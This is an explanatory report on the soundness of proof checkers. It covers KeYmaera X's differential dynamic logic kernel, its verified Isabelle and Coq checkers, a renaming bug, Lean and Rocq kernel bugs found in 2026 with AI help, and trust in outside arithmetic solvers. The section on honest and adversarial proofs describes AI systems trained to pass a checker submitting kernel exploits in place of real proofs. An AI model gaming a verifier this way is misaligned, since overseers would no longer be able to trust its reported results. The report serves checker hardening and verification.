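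In a hybrid game, another driver might choose her acceleration to cause a crash, and a formula describes what one player can guarantee whatever the other does. Some axioms of dL are false for games, and Fulton and Platzer warn that a prover for both logics has to keep them separate. One such axiom is that if p → q and p both hold after every run of a program, then so does q. Suppose a player may set x to 0 or 1. She can guarantee x = 1 by choosing 1, and she can guarantee "if x = 1, then 0 = 1" by choosing 0, since the condition is then false. The axiom would then imply that she can guarantee 0 = 1, which is impossible. Using the same axiom file for both logics without distinguishing them would make the game prover unsound, even if its substitution code were correct.

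In refinement logic, the formula α ≤ β means that α refines β: β can reach every state that α can reach from the current state. So if β is safe, α is too. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) applies this to a car that must stop before a wall. One version of the controller runs at least every T seconds, which is realistic. The other is certain to run just before the car leaves a safe region, which is unrealistic but easier to prove safe. An engineer can prove the easier version safe and then show that the realistic one refines it.

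Prebet and Platzer report that they added the core of this logic to KeYmaera X in 4 hours, with about 300 lines of code, mostly the new axioms. That is good evidence that the design is easy to extend, but all of the added code is soundness-critical, and 300 lines is more than a seventh of a 2,000-line kernel.

The few hours of programming also came after a good deal of theory. Prebet and Platzer found that refinements need an unexpected definition of free variables. For example, the formula `?true ≤ x := 1` compares a program that does nothing with one that sets x to 1. Neither program reads x, so x is free in neither. But x is free in the formula, which is true only if x is already 1, since otherwise doing nothing ends in a state that the assignment cannot reach. A kernel that did not treat it as free would allow substitutions like the one that produced `[x := 1] x = 1 ↔ x = 1`. The new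 semantics also made some proof rules from the earlier version of refinement logic unsound. The equations `x' = 1` and `x' = 2`, for instance, can reach the same values of x but are no longer equivalent, because they leave different values in x'.

The logic for communicating programs deals with hybrid programs that run in parallel and exchange messages, such as the controllers in a convoy of cars. Prebet and Platzer cite it as another logic with a uniform substitution calculus and note that it assumes all the parallel programs share a global clock.

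## Has the kernel itself been proved sound?

Platzer proved on paper that his uniform substitution calculus is sound, which means that every formula derivable from the dL axioms and rules is valid. A program that checks dL proofs needs its own soundness proof, because it could still compute free variables or apply substitutions incorrectly. Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017), in *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*, wrote such checkers in two general-purpose proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq (now Rocq), and proved that they accept only valid formulas. These checkers support fewer proof steps than KeYmaera X. People who verify cars and aircraft instead run the Scala code of the KeYmaera X kernel, which Bohrer and colleagues did not prove sound, and there still seems to be no such proof.

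However, their work uncovered an error in the Scala code, because proving an operation sound required them to work out exactly which conditions it needs.

### From definitions to a soundness theorem

Proving anything about dL in Isabelle or Coq requires first defining dL there. Bohrer and colleagues represent formulas and hybrid programs as data and define when a formula is true in a state. This approach, called a deep embedding, lets them state theorems about all dL formulas at once. They describe these definitions as the trusted specification, because no proof can show that they are the right ones. If the definition of a differential equation were wrong, Isabelle would be checking a soundness proof for a logic other than dL.

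Some of the definitions are easy to get wrong. In the Isabelle version, each variable in a system of equations changes at the sum of the rates from the individual equations. This works for `x' = 1, y' = 2` because each equation contributes zero to the other's variable. But it would make x grow at rate 3 in `x' = 1, x' = 2`, so a separate condition excludes systems with two equations for the same variable. Also, `x' = 1, y' = 0` and `x' = 1` both leave y constant, but only the longer system sets y' to 0.

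From the definitions, Bohrer and colleagues prove two lemmas about variables:

- **Coincidence:** if two states agree on the free variables of an expression, the expression has the same value in both.
- **Bound effect:** running a program changes only its bound variables.

These lemmas justify the way the checker calculates free and bound variables, which the admissibility check relies on.

To establish soundness, we then have to prove that uniform substitution preserves validity whenever the admissibility check passes, that each axiom is valid, and that the few remaining rules preserve validity. Every proof then starts from valid formulas and preserves validity at each step, so its last line is valid too. Proving the axioms valid is manageable because each one is a single formula rather than a schema.

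The proof of the substitution theorem follows Platzer's argument, in which each symbol takes the meaning of its replacement. The formal version needs more care about which functions a symbol may stand for, because the differential (f(x))' makes sense only if f has a derivative. The Coq version also allows x'', x''' and so on, so it requires functions that can be differentiated any number of times. Proving that every replacement again gives such a function took a long argument about nested partial derivatives. The Isabelle version leaves out x'' and requires only a continuous first derivative.

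Both versions also split substitution into two operations, one that replaces symbols and another that fills in their arguments. A proof assistant accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function always terminates, which is easier for two simple functions than for one complicated one. The verified algorithm is therefore written differently from Platzer's, but it is equivalent.

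### What the differential-equation axioms need from analysis

Most of the axioms have short proofs. The exceptions are three axioms about differential equations, which depend on theorems about real functions.

The invariant axiom needs the mean value theorem. Let g be the difference between the two sides of an inequality, so that the claim is g ≥ 0. Suppose that g ≥ 0 at the start and that its rate of change g' is never negative during the motion. For any later time t, the mean value theorem gives a moment s between 0 and t with

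g(t) − g(0) = t · g'(s).

The right-hand side is not negative, so g(t) ≥ g(0) ≥ 0. Bohrer and colleagues prove the axiom for ≥ and for >, and other cases can be derived in dL. For example, the claim that "P and Q" is invariant can be split into one claim about P and another about Q.

The solution axiom applies to equations with a constant rate, `x' = c`. It replaces the motion with a jump to x + ct, for every duration t that the domain constraint allows. This is sound only if no other motion satisfies the equation. The Isabelle proof uses the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees that a differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point if its right-hand side satisfies a mild continuity condition. Coquelicot, the analysis library used in Coq, did not contain this theorem, so the Coq proof shows uniqueness directly by integrating the constant rate.

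The ghost axiom, which adds a new variable y with its own equation, is harder. It is an equivalence, and one direction is much easier to prove than the other. If a property of x holds after every run of the original system, it also holds after every run of the enlarged system, because any such run is a run of the original if we ignore y. The converse is harder because each run of the original system needs a matching run of the enlarged one, which exists only if y has a solution for the whole duration.

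One example adds `y' = x³·y + 2·y` to `x' = x²`. Substituting the values from a particular run of x into the new equation leaves only y and time. The equation is still linear in y, so its solution exists for as long as its coefficients are defined. The proof needs the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, so Bohrer and colleagues completed it in Isabelle but proved only the easy direction in Coq. Proofs normally use the direction missing in Coq, as in the argument above that a car with velocity −x never reaches the wall.

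### The renaming bug

KeYmaera X stores its axioms with fixed variable names, so a proof about a speed v may have to rename the x in an axiom. Uniform renaming swaps two variables everywhere, such as x and y, along with x' and y'. In a formula [x := e]φ, bound renaming changes only the assigned variable and its occurrences in φ, leaving the expression e unchanged.

The following formula is valid, since the program has just given x the value of x':

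`[x := x'] x = x'`

Bound renaming of x to y turns it into

`[y := x'] y = y'`

which is false whenever x' and y' differ. The kernel should have refused this step, but it accepted it.

Comparing states shows which condition was missing. Suppose x = 5, y = 7, x' = 1 and y' = 0 at the start.

| Variable | After `x := x'` | After `y := x'` | After `y := x'`, with the names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
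| x | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| y | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| x' | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y' | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The renamed φ is true after `y := x'` exactly if the original φ is true in the state in the last column. For renaming to be safe, φ must therefore have the same truth value in that state as in the state after `x := x'`. The two states agree on x but may differ on the other three variables. By the coincidence lemma, the step is sound if φ does not depend on any of those three:

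{y, y', x'} ∩ FV(φ) = ∅

KeYmaera X did not check x'. Bohrer and colleagues call this part of the condition counter-intuitive, and it is easy to overlook because the program assigns to x but not to x'. In the example, φ is x = x', so the correct condition rules out the step.

Someone could derive 0 = 1 from `[y := x'] y = y'`, and then any safety claim, as with the faulty substitution shown earlier. Nobody seems to have done this by accident. Bohrer and colleagues found that no existing code in KeYmaera X depended on the bug, so correcting the condition fixed it. The release notes for KeYmaera X 4.2.1, from September 2016, list fixes for bound renaming marked "unexploited", probably for the same bug.

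Bohrer and colleagues found a bug only in renaming, the one part of the kernel without a prior proof on paper. This is some reason to trust the parts that Platzer had already proved, although a single bug is not much to generalize from. The bug also suggests that keeping a kernel small is not a sufficient safeguard. The kernel was only about 1,700 lines long, and people had reviewed it, but they found the missing check only when someone tried to prove renaming correct.

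### Gaps in the 2017 proofs, and what has changed

The two formalizations omit several things that KeYmaera X users rely on:

- Neither version supports arithmetic reasoning. A proof can leave facts about real numbers as open goals, or someone can add them as axioms and prove them by hand in Isabelle or Coq.
- The ghost axiom covers only single equations, and the effect axiom is less flexible than the one in KeYmaera X. Even a simple car model has one equation for position and another for speed, so proofs about vehicles often need the general forms.
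- The Coq version lacks the hard direction of the ghost axiom.
- Both versions cover only part of the sequent calculus.
- The checkers run inside Isabelle and Coq, and the authors left a standalone verified kernel for later.

The checkers were tried on two small examples, the splitting of an invariant "P and Q" and the car with constant acceleration whose proof appears step by step in the previous section. These examples show that the approach works, but they are much smaller than an industrial proof with thousands of steps.

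The most useful later addition connects KeYmaera X to Isabelle. Version 4.4.1 of KeYmaera X, from January 2018, can convert its proof terms into a form that the Isabelle checker reads. The checker, a separate program, can then recheck a KeYmaera X proof if the proof uses only steps the checker supports. The checker is publicly available in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of Isabelle developments, under the title *Differential Dynamic Logic*.

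*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) reports that KeYmaera X still handles real arithmetic outside the kernel, by passing goals to the external tools Z3 or Mathematica. The paper leaves rechecking its own KeYmaera X proofs in a general-purpose prover (Isabelle, Rocq or PVS) to future work. Neither the paper nor the release notes up to the end of 2019 report a general ghost axiom for the Isabelle and Coq versions, the missing direction in Coq or a standalone verified kernel, so these gaps are probably still open.

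The kernel has since diverged from what the 2017 proofs describe. KeYmaera X added hybrid games in version 4.3, but both formalizations cover only hybrid programs and include the axiom about p → q that fails for games. Version 4.7, from June 2019, introduced a faster substitution algorithm that makes a single pass over the formula, while the 2017 theorem covers the older method. Platzer published an Isabelle formalization of differential game logic the same year and proved a one-pass substitution sound in it. That fills part of the gap for the logic, but it too is not a proof about the Scala code.

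### Is a small kernel safer than a large proof assistant?

Checking a dL proof in Isabelle or Coq means trusting a larger program than the KeYmaera X kernel. Bohrer and colleagues give these line counts:

| Component | Lines |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X kernel | about 1,700 |
| Isabelle/Pure, the core of Isabelle | 8,913 |
| Coq's kernel | 16,538 |
| Coq's standalone checker for compiled files | 6,720 |
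| Isabelle formalization of dL | 14,614 |
| Coq formalization of dL, specifications | 9,364 |
| Coq formalization of dL, proofs | 16,406 |

Even Isabelle's core, the smaller of the two, is about five times the size of the KeYmaera X kernel. The definitions of dL and those in the analysis libraries must also be trusted. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge the irony that a verified checker inside a proof assistant has a larger trusted computing base than the unverified kernel.

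The totals overstate the difference somewhat, because Isabelle and Coq check the proofs in a formalization, so a reader does not have to trust those lines. She still has to read the definitions of dL's syntax and semantics and the statement of the final theorem, which make up a small part of the 14,614 lines in Isabelle.

Bohrer and colleagues also argue that the formalizations address the risk of a false axiom, which a smaller kernel cannot do. Reducing the amount of code makes programming errors less likely, but even a kernel of a hundred lines would prove false theorems if one of its axioms were false. They also point to the scrutiny that Isabelle and Coq receive.

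Their other argument, that several independent checkers would all have to miss a mistake, also applies to proof terms. They say they can't tell whether a small unverified kernel or a checker inside a larger proof assistant is easier to get right. They are confident only that using both is better than using either alone.

How independent the Isabelle and Coq versions are depends on the kind of mistake. Two teams developed them largely separately, with different libraries and different treatments of variables, so they are unlikely to have made the same programming error. But both started from Platzer's definition of dL, and if that definition misdescribed how a hybrid program behaves, both versions would probably repeat the mistake. The benefit for a particular safety proof also depends on somebody running it through a second checker. If a proof had exploited the renaming bug, the Isabelle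 checker would have rejected the step because its renaming rule includes the missing condition, but that would not have helped a user who ran only KeYmaera X.

### Hybrid systems without a dL kernel

An engineer can also work in a general-purpose prover from the beginning. Daggitt and colleagues distinguish two approaches: embedding a logic such as dL, as researchers have done in PVS, Isabelle and Rocq, or defining the car or medical device directly in the prover's language and proving it safe with ordinary mathematics. They take the second approach. They proved their crosswind example, which moves in discrete steps, safe in four provers. They then used Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller and continuous dynamics stays safe indefinitely, which they believe is the first such result in a general-purpose prover.

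A direct proof does not depend on the dL axioms or on a substitution algorithm, so the renaming bug could not have affected it. But the prover has no built-in definition of a hybrid program, so someone has to define what a run of the system is, and a mistake in that definition can make the theorem describe a different system. The user also loses some convenience of a deep embedding, which Bohrer and colleagues point out lets a checker inspect the formula as data and automatically decide whether a variable clash makes a step unsound.

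Milehins and Marghitu (2026), in *Repeated Binary Direct Collinear Impacts Under Incremental Contact Laws With Residual Indentation*, show how much depends on getting the definitions right. They describe repeated collisions between two bodies using a different theory of hybrid systems from dL's, and verified its main properties in Lean 4, another general-purpose prover. They found no existing Lean version of this theory, so they built a small library for it. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote most of the formalization under their guidance. Lean checks the proofs, but Milehins and Marghitu note that a reader still has to trust Lean and judge whether the definitions and theorems express what they are meant to. To help the reader judge this, they list where the formal statements differ from those in their article.

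Lean also has a deep embedding of dL, dLean, which Enes and Prebet released in 2026. Qian and Platzer used it to build a checker for the sets that a reachability analysis tool computes. They proved the following theorem in Lean once and for all:

∀π ∀Φ: check(π, Φ) = true → Φ is valid

Here Φ is a dL safety formula about a differential equation, and π is a certificate extracted from the tool's computation. The tool need not be free of bugs, because the checker tests the certificate itself. Qian and Platzer extracted 17 certificates from three tools. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejection does not prove that the computed sets were wrong, but these rejections led Qian and Platzer to look for concrete errors, and they found one in each of those two tools. In a small example with `x' = x²`, Flow* reported a system as safe although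 its exact solution exceeds the safety limit by about 0.00000005.

Qian and Platzer also wrote a version for KeYmaera X, as a tactic that leaves the kernel unchanged. It was far slower than the Lean checker, mainly because KeYmaera X lacks fast arithmetic on concrete numbers. On one model of a chemical reaction, it took 459 seconds for the first 10 steps of a 10,001-step certificate, while the Lean checker verified the whole certificate in 103 seconds.

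The Lean checker is fast partly because it uses a shortcut that enlarges the trusted base. Lean's kernel normally checks every step of a proof. Here, Lean compiles the checker to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer "true" as an additional axiom, which appears when a user lists the theorem's axioms. The soundness theorem covers the checker as Qian and Platzer wrote it in Lean, but not the compiler, so a compiler bug could still lead Lean to accept a false safety formula as a theorem.

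## What do the kernel bugs found in 2026 show about trusting a checker?

In 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make Rocq and Lean accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true and implies every other statement. Researchers have formalized dL in both provers, and many more people use and inspect the Rocq and Lean kernels than the KeYmaera X kernel.

Proof checkers had such bugs before 2026. Coq's developers keep a list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, some of which are still unfixed. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about one of the Lean bugs, acknowledges that Isabelle and many other provers have had soundness bugs. AI models seem to have made these bugs easier to find.

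### What these kernels have to check

The KeYmaera X kernel starts from a fixed list of axioms, whereas Rocq and Lean let users define new types, and their kernels must derive the rules for reasoning about each one. For example, the natural numbers are an inductive type in which each number is either zero or the successor of another number. Lean's kernel uses this definition to generate a recursor, which is a principle of induction together with a rule for computing with it. If the kernel generated a wrong recursor for some unusual type, it could accept false theorems about that type.

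In both provers, a proof is a kind of program. A proof about all numbers may call itself on a smaller number, which is ordinary induction. If it could call itself on the same number, it would assume what it is meant to prove, and anyone could "prove" any claim this way. Rocq therefore has a guard checker, which accepts a recursive definition only if it can establish that the calls end. Both provers also sort types into levels, called universes, to prevent paradoxes about types that contain themselves.

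### From the first reports to the Rocq bugs

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on 4 January, presents a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed SafeVerify, a tool for checking submitted Lean proofs. The proof used unsafe code to give the kernel a malformed number.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says a researcher using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Public advisories describe three Rocq bugs from this period, but it is unclear whether all three are among the seven.

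Two of the bugs are in Rocq's guard checker. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits the first to Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard. When several functions call one another, the guard checker must determine which arguments stay the same from call to call, but it inspected only the calls that a function makes to itself. If two functions called only each other, it therefore treated every argument as unchanged, even one that grew each time. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes the second bug, in which a function uses an equation between two types to convert its argument from one to the other. The guard checker keeps a record of the argument's recursive structure but did not recheck that record after the conversion.

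The third bug affects universe checking, which a user can switch off inside a module and Rocq should switch back on when the module ends. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, Rocq restored the setting that users see but not a second copy inside the kernel. It then reported the check as enabled while the kernel went on accepting terms that should fail it. This is enough to prove False without any axioms, so a user who listed the axioms behind a theorem would see nothing wrong. An honest user is more likely to run into this bug than any other described here. She might switch off the check for one awkward definition, make an ordinary mistake later in the file and get no error message.

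### The Lean bugs of July and August

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel checks that the value of each new definition or theorem contains no free variables. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) explains that the kernel lacked this check for opaque declarations, whose values are hidden from later proofs. The renaming bug in KeYmaera X was also a missing condition on free variables. Exploiting the Lean bug required a malicious metaprogram, a program that runs in the same process as the kernel while Lean is reading a file. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such a program already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

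The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. According to de Moura's account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later.

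The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. The kernel replaces the inner part (the list of trees) with an auxiliary type and checks that instead. But the inner type may take a phantom parameter, an argument that its constructors never use. This argument disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it, and an attacker could put a meaningless expression there. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, from a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, now contains such an expression, which a correct checker must reject. Lean's front end, which reads source files, always caught the error, so exploiting the bug required a metaprogram that sent the declaration straight to the kernel.

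Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed three more soundness bugs. In one, the kernel failed to recognize that some universe expressions can turn out to mean Prop, Lean's universe of propositions. In another, a user could choose a name that clashed with one the kernel generates for its auxiliary types. The third was in Lean's module system.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the fixes, which were released on 21 August.

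- **Equality cache.** The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal can miss some equalities. It may find that a equals b and b equals c, yet answer "no" when asked directly about a and c. The kernel also stored its successes in groups, so after the first two questions it would answer "yes" to the third. Here "yes" is the correct answer, but the kernel's other code relied on getting the same answer every time. A crafted input used the inconsistency to produce a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule.
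- **Proposition test.** Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must stop users from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, two equal proofs could carry the numbers 0 and 1, and 0 would equal 1. When the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition, it answered "no" and skipped this safeguard. It should have rejected the expression.
- **Reference counter.** Lean counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could push the count past its maximum, so that Lean released memory still in use. An attacker could extend this into a proof of False.

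The third fault is in the runtime system that executes the kernel, so someone could read every line of the kernel's logic without finding it. The same release stopped using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers, because their bugs could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases.

### A false proof with a correct kernel

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the error was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string, not in the kernel. If someone asks for one byte at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits evaluated the function both ways and so proved that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

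This works only with `native_decide`, which adds an axiom that appears when someone lists the theorem's axioms. Qian and Platzer's Lean checker uses the same kind of shortcut, relying on compiled code. Nothing suggests that their checker depends on the faulty string function, but the bug is a real case of compiled Lean code behaving differently from its definition.

### Which checkers stopped which bugs

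Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. The person who wants the proof writes the intended statement in a separate file. Comparator checks whether the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly and which axioms it uses, then runs one or more kernels on an exported copy of the proof. The export is plain data, so code in the submitted files cannot interfere with the kernel that reads it.

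Comparator can use checkers other than Lean's own kernel. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in the programming language Rust, while lean4lean is written in Lean itself. The table shows how the checkers fared.

| Fault, with date of fix | Where a false proof could pass | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque values, 22 July | Lean's kernel, with hostile code in the same process | comparator |
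| Phantom parameters, 28 July | Lean's kernel, comparator, lean4lean, older versions of nanoda | updated nanoda |
| Universe expressions that may mean Prop, 10 August | Lean's kernel, comparator | comparator with an external checker such as nanoda |
| Equality cache, 21 August | Lean's kernel | nanoda |
| Proposition test, 21 August | Lean's kernel, nanoda | probably lean4lean |
| Reference counter, 21 August | Lean's kernel | nanoda |

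Comparator prevents attacks that need access to the kernel's process, but it cannot make up for a missing check in the kernel it calls. A second kernel helped in most of the other cases. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

The proposition test is a clear exception, since two programs written by different people in different languages accepted the same invalid proof. Both use the same logic, and a mistake in implementing one of its rules can occur in any language. Copying is a more direct cause of shared bugs. Lean4lean had the phantom-parameter bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda. The copy rejects all 49 invalid proofs in the arena's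 tests, but it may still share undiscovered bugs with nanoda.

The Collatz disproof got past two kernels in a different way. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel ignored, but older versions of nanoda failed to verify a type name in one kind of expression, and the disproof put such an expression in the place Lean's kernel left unchecked. According to de Moura, Kumar believed it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had been reported shortly before, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find the Lean bug.

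Two checkers with unrelated errors will rarely both accept the same wrong proof by accident, but someone who knows a bug in each can combine the bugs to fool both. If each checker wrongly accepts one ordinary proof in a million, both will wrongly accept about one in a trillion. This calculation does not apply to a proof designed to fool them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns about combining bugs in this way and advises people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

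### Honest and adversarial proofs

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Selsam's three bugs all need deliberately constructed input. An honest user is unlikely to construct a nested type with a meaningless phantom argument and bypass the front end to submit it. The bugs matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to someone who processes only her own code. Lean users had already discussed this difference in December 2025, in a conversation that touched on cash bounties for proofs (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

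AI systems blur this distinction. If a developer trains a model to produce whatever the kernel accepts, an exploit earns the same reward as a proof. A program that tries millions of candidates and keeps the accepted ones can also end up keeping an exploit, even if nobody intended it to cheat. Such a search can reach inputs that people would never write. It is most likely to keep searching when the claim is false, which is also when the checker matters most for a safety proof.

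The proofs can also be far too long to read. Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been formalizing himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard looked for signs of an exploit in Claude's proof by having an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged roughly 100 lines, few enough for a person to inspect.

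Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions that Buzzard proposed in November for any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Eight days after he proposed them, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favour. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained the statement, and several checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof.

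Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. This addresses the weakness that nanoda and Lean's kernel shared, because proving a checker correct should expose a mistake in its method even if other programs make the same one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds to check the proof on 64 processor threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80. He used a newer con-leche because the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 did not support one of the proof's inductive types and had declined it. Running con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, since it is a compiled Lean program.

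### Consequences for dL

Most of these bugs could not occur in the KeYmaera X kernel, because its logic, dL, has no inductive types, recursors, guard checker or universes, and a proof cannot introduce a new type whose rules the kernel must generate. An attacker has to work with the same short list of axioms as an honest user, and so has much less to exploit than in Rocq or Lean.

Other parts of the kernel carry similar risks, including the handling of free and bound variables, where the renaming bug arose. Scala's runtime could also have faults, as Lean's did, and so could outside arithmetic tools such as Z3.

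Nobody appears to have published adversarial testing of KeYmaera X comparable to the 2026 work on Lean and Rocq, so its kernel could have bugs that such testing would find. Lean's kernel had many more users, yet the error in its proposition test remained until someone searched for bugs with a strong model. The same kind of search would take little effort on KeYmaera X's kernel, which is about 2,000 lines of Scala. The most useful targets would be the substitution and renaming code, the arithmetic interface, and the features added since the 2017 soundness proofs.

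How an AI system submits a dL proof also matters. A list of proof steps, which the prover reads as text, can only make the kernel apply its rules. Scala code that runs inside the prover's process might interfere with the kernel directly, as the metaprograms did in Lean. Checking a proof term in a separate process, for example with the Isabelle checker, would avoid this risk. Qian and Platzer's reachability certificates are also just data, read by a fixed Lean program, so a hostile certificate could not declare a nested type or run a metaprogram, although it might still trigger a fault in the compiled code.

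## Who checks the real arithmetic?

Almost every dL proof ends in formulas about real numbers, and the KeYmaera X kernel has no rules for proving them. Instead, KeYmaera X sends them to other programs and accepts their answers. Mitsch and Platzer (2020), in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*, count 1,033 lines for arithmetic in the core rules of the old KeYmaera and none in those of KeYmaera X.

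### What remains of the car

In the proof about the car on a line, the invariant reduces the safety claim to a single control cycle. The controller has picked a speed v that passes the test, and the car then moves for t seconds, with t at most T. The solution axiom, which Bohrer and colleagues proved sound for constant rates, replaces this motion with the position p + tv that it leads to. The remaining goal is

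p > 0 ∧ p + Tv > 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t ≤ T → p + tv > 0

for all real numbers p, v, T and t. It contains no program and no differential equation. Since the car's theorem also assumes T > 0, we can prove the goal by hand as before, by writing p + tv as a weighted average of p and p + Tv.

A prover needs a method that doesn't depend on someone noticing this. Quantifier elimination is a procedure that turns a formula containing "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent one without them. For example, "there is an x with ax² + bx + c = 0" becomes a condition on the coefficients:

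(a ≠ 0 ∧ b² − 4ac ≥ 0) ∨ (a = 0 ∧ b ≠ 0) ∨ (a = 0 ∧ b = 0 ∧ c = 0)

If the original formula quantifies over all its variables, the result is true or false. We can also eliminate only some variables. For T ≥ 0, eliminating t from "p + tv > 0 for all t between 0 and T" gives p > 0 ∧ p + Tv > 0. The first condition is the invariant and the second is the controller's test, so the test permits exactly those speeds that keep the car safe until the next decision.

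### Why extra variables cost so much

Tarski proved in the 1940s that quantifiers can always be eliminated from formulas built from polynomials and comparisons. *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025) recounts that his algorithm was impractical because no finite tower of exponents bounds its complexity. In 1975 Collins proposed a much faster algorithm, cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), but its complexity is still doubly exponential in the number of variables.

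CAD removes one variable at a time. To remove x, it must find where the roots of two polynomials in x meet as the other variables change. For each pair, it computes a new polynomial in the remaining variables whose zeros include those places. Ten polynomials form 45 pairs, 45 form 990, and 990 form 489,555, so removing three variables can turn ten polynomials into almost half a million. Their degrees grow too. Each step roughly squares the size of the problem, so the exponent doubles with every variable removed.

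How a prover formulates an arithmetic problem therefore matters a great deal. In an example from Mitsch and Platzer, x starts equal to y, a program runs `x := x + 1`, `x := 2x` and `x := x − 2`, and the claim is that x = 2y at the end. KeYmaeraD, an experimental sister of KeYmaera, gave each assignment a new variable and so produced a problem with five variables. Substituting the values instead leaves 2(x + 1) − 2 = 2y, which has only two. According to Mitsch and Platzer, one superfluous formula can make the difference between getting an answer within a second and getting none within a day.

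KeYmaera X leaves this tidying to tactics, and users can hide assumptions they think are irrelevant. Neither can make the result unsound, because a claim that follows from some of the assumptions also follows from all of them.

### What KeYmaera X trusts

KeYmaera X's download page lists three arithmetic tools. Mathematica, a commercial computer algebra system, gives the best functionality. The Wolfram Engine is a free alternative from the same company. Z3, an open-source solver, comes with the prover but can do less. Recent versions keep this arrangement. For example, LS-Lab (2025), the group that publishes the prover, fixed the automatic detection of newer Mathematica versions in release 5.1.2.

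The project's home page describes KeYmaera X as having a 2,000-line microkernel that "isolates all soundness-critical reasoning". This is a fair description of the dL rules, but it leaves out the arithmetic. The release notes for version 4.8 refer to "trusted external QE tools" (QE is quantifier elimination), and Fulton and colleagues' 2015 slides show quantifier elimination inside the soundness-critical kernel. Mitsch and Platzer count about 2,000 lines, or about 7,000 with parsing, printing and the code that communicates with the solvers. Neither figure includes the solvers themselves, and Mathematica's source code is not public.

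Only some uses of Mathematica add to the trusted base. According to its code documentation, KeYmaera X also uses the same connection to solve differential equations, generate invariants and look for counterexamples. A wrong invariant does not affect soundness, because the kernel has to prove it before using it. But an answer from quantifier elimination becomes part of the proof without a further check.

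According to the code documentation, a KeYmaera X certificate does not record the certificates it was derived from, so a theorem that relies on Mathematica looks the same as one that relies on Z3. Any record of the solver has to be kept elsewhere, for example with the stored arithmetic lemmas. A team that expects outside review of its proof would do well to save each arithmetic formula with the name and version of the solver that settled it.

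### Wrong answers from solvers

Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues (2021), in *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic*, call the use of unverified solvers a weak link in KeYmaera X proofs. They tested four solvers on benchmark problems, posing many of them both as stated and negated. A solver that returns "true" for both a formula and its negation has made a mistake, so this test can catch errors even when nobody knows the right answer.

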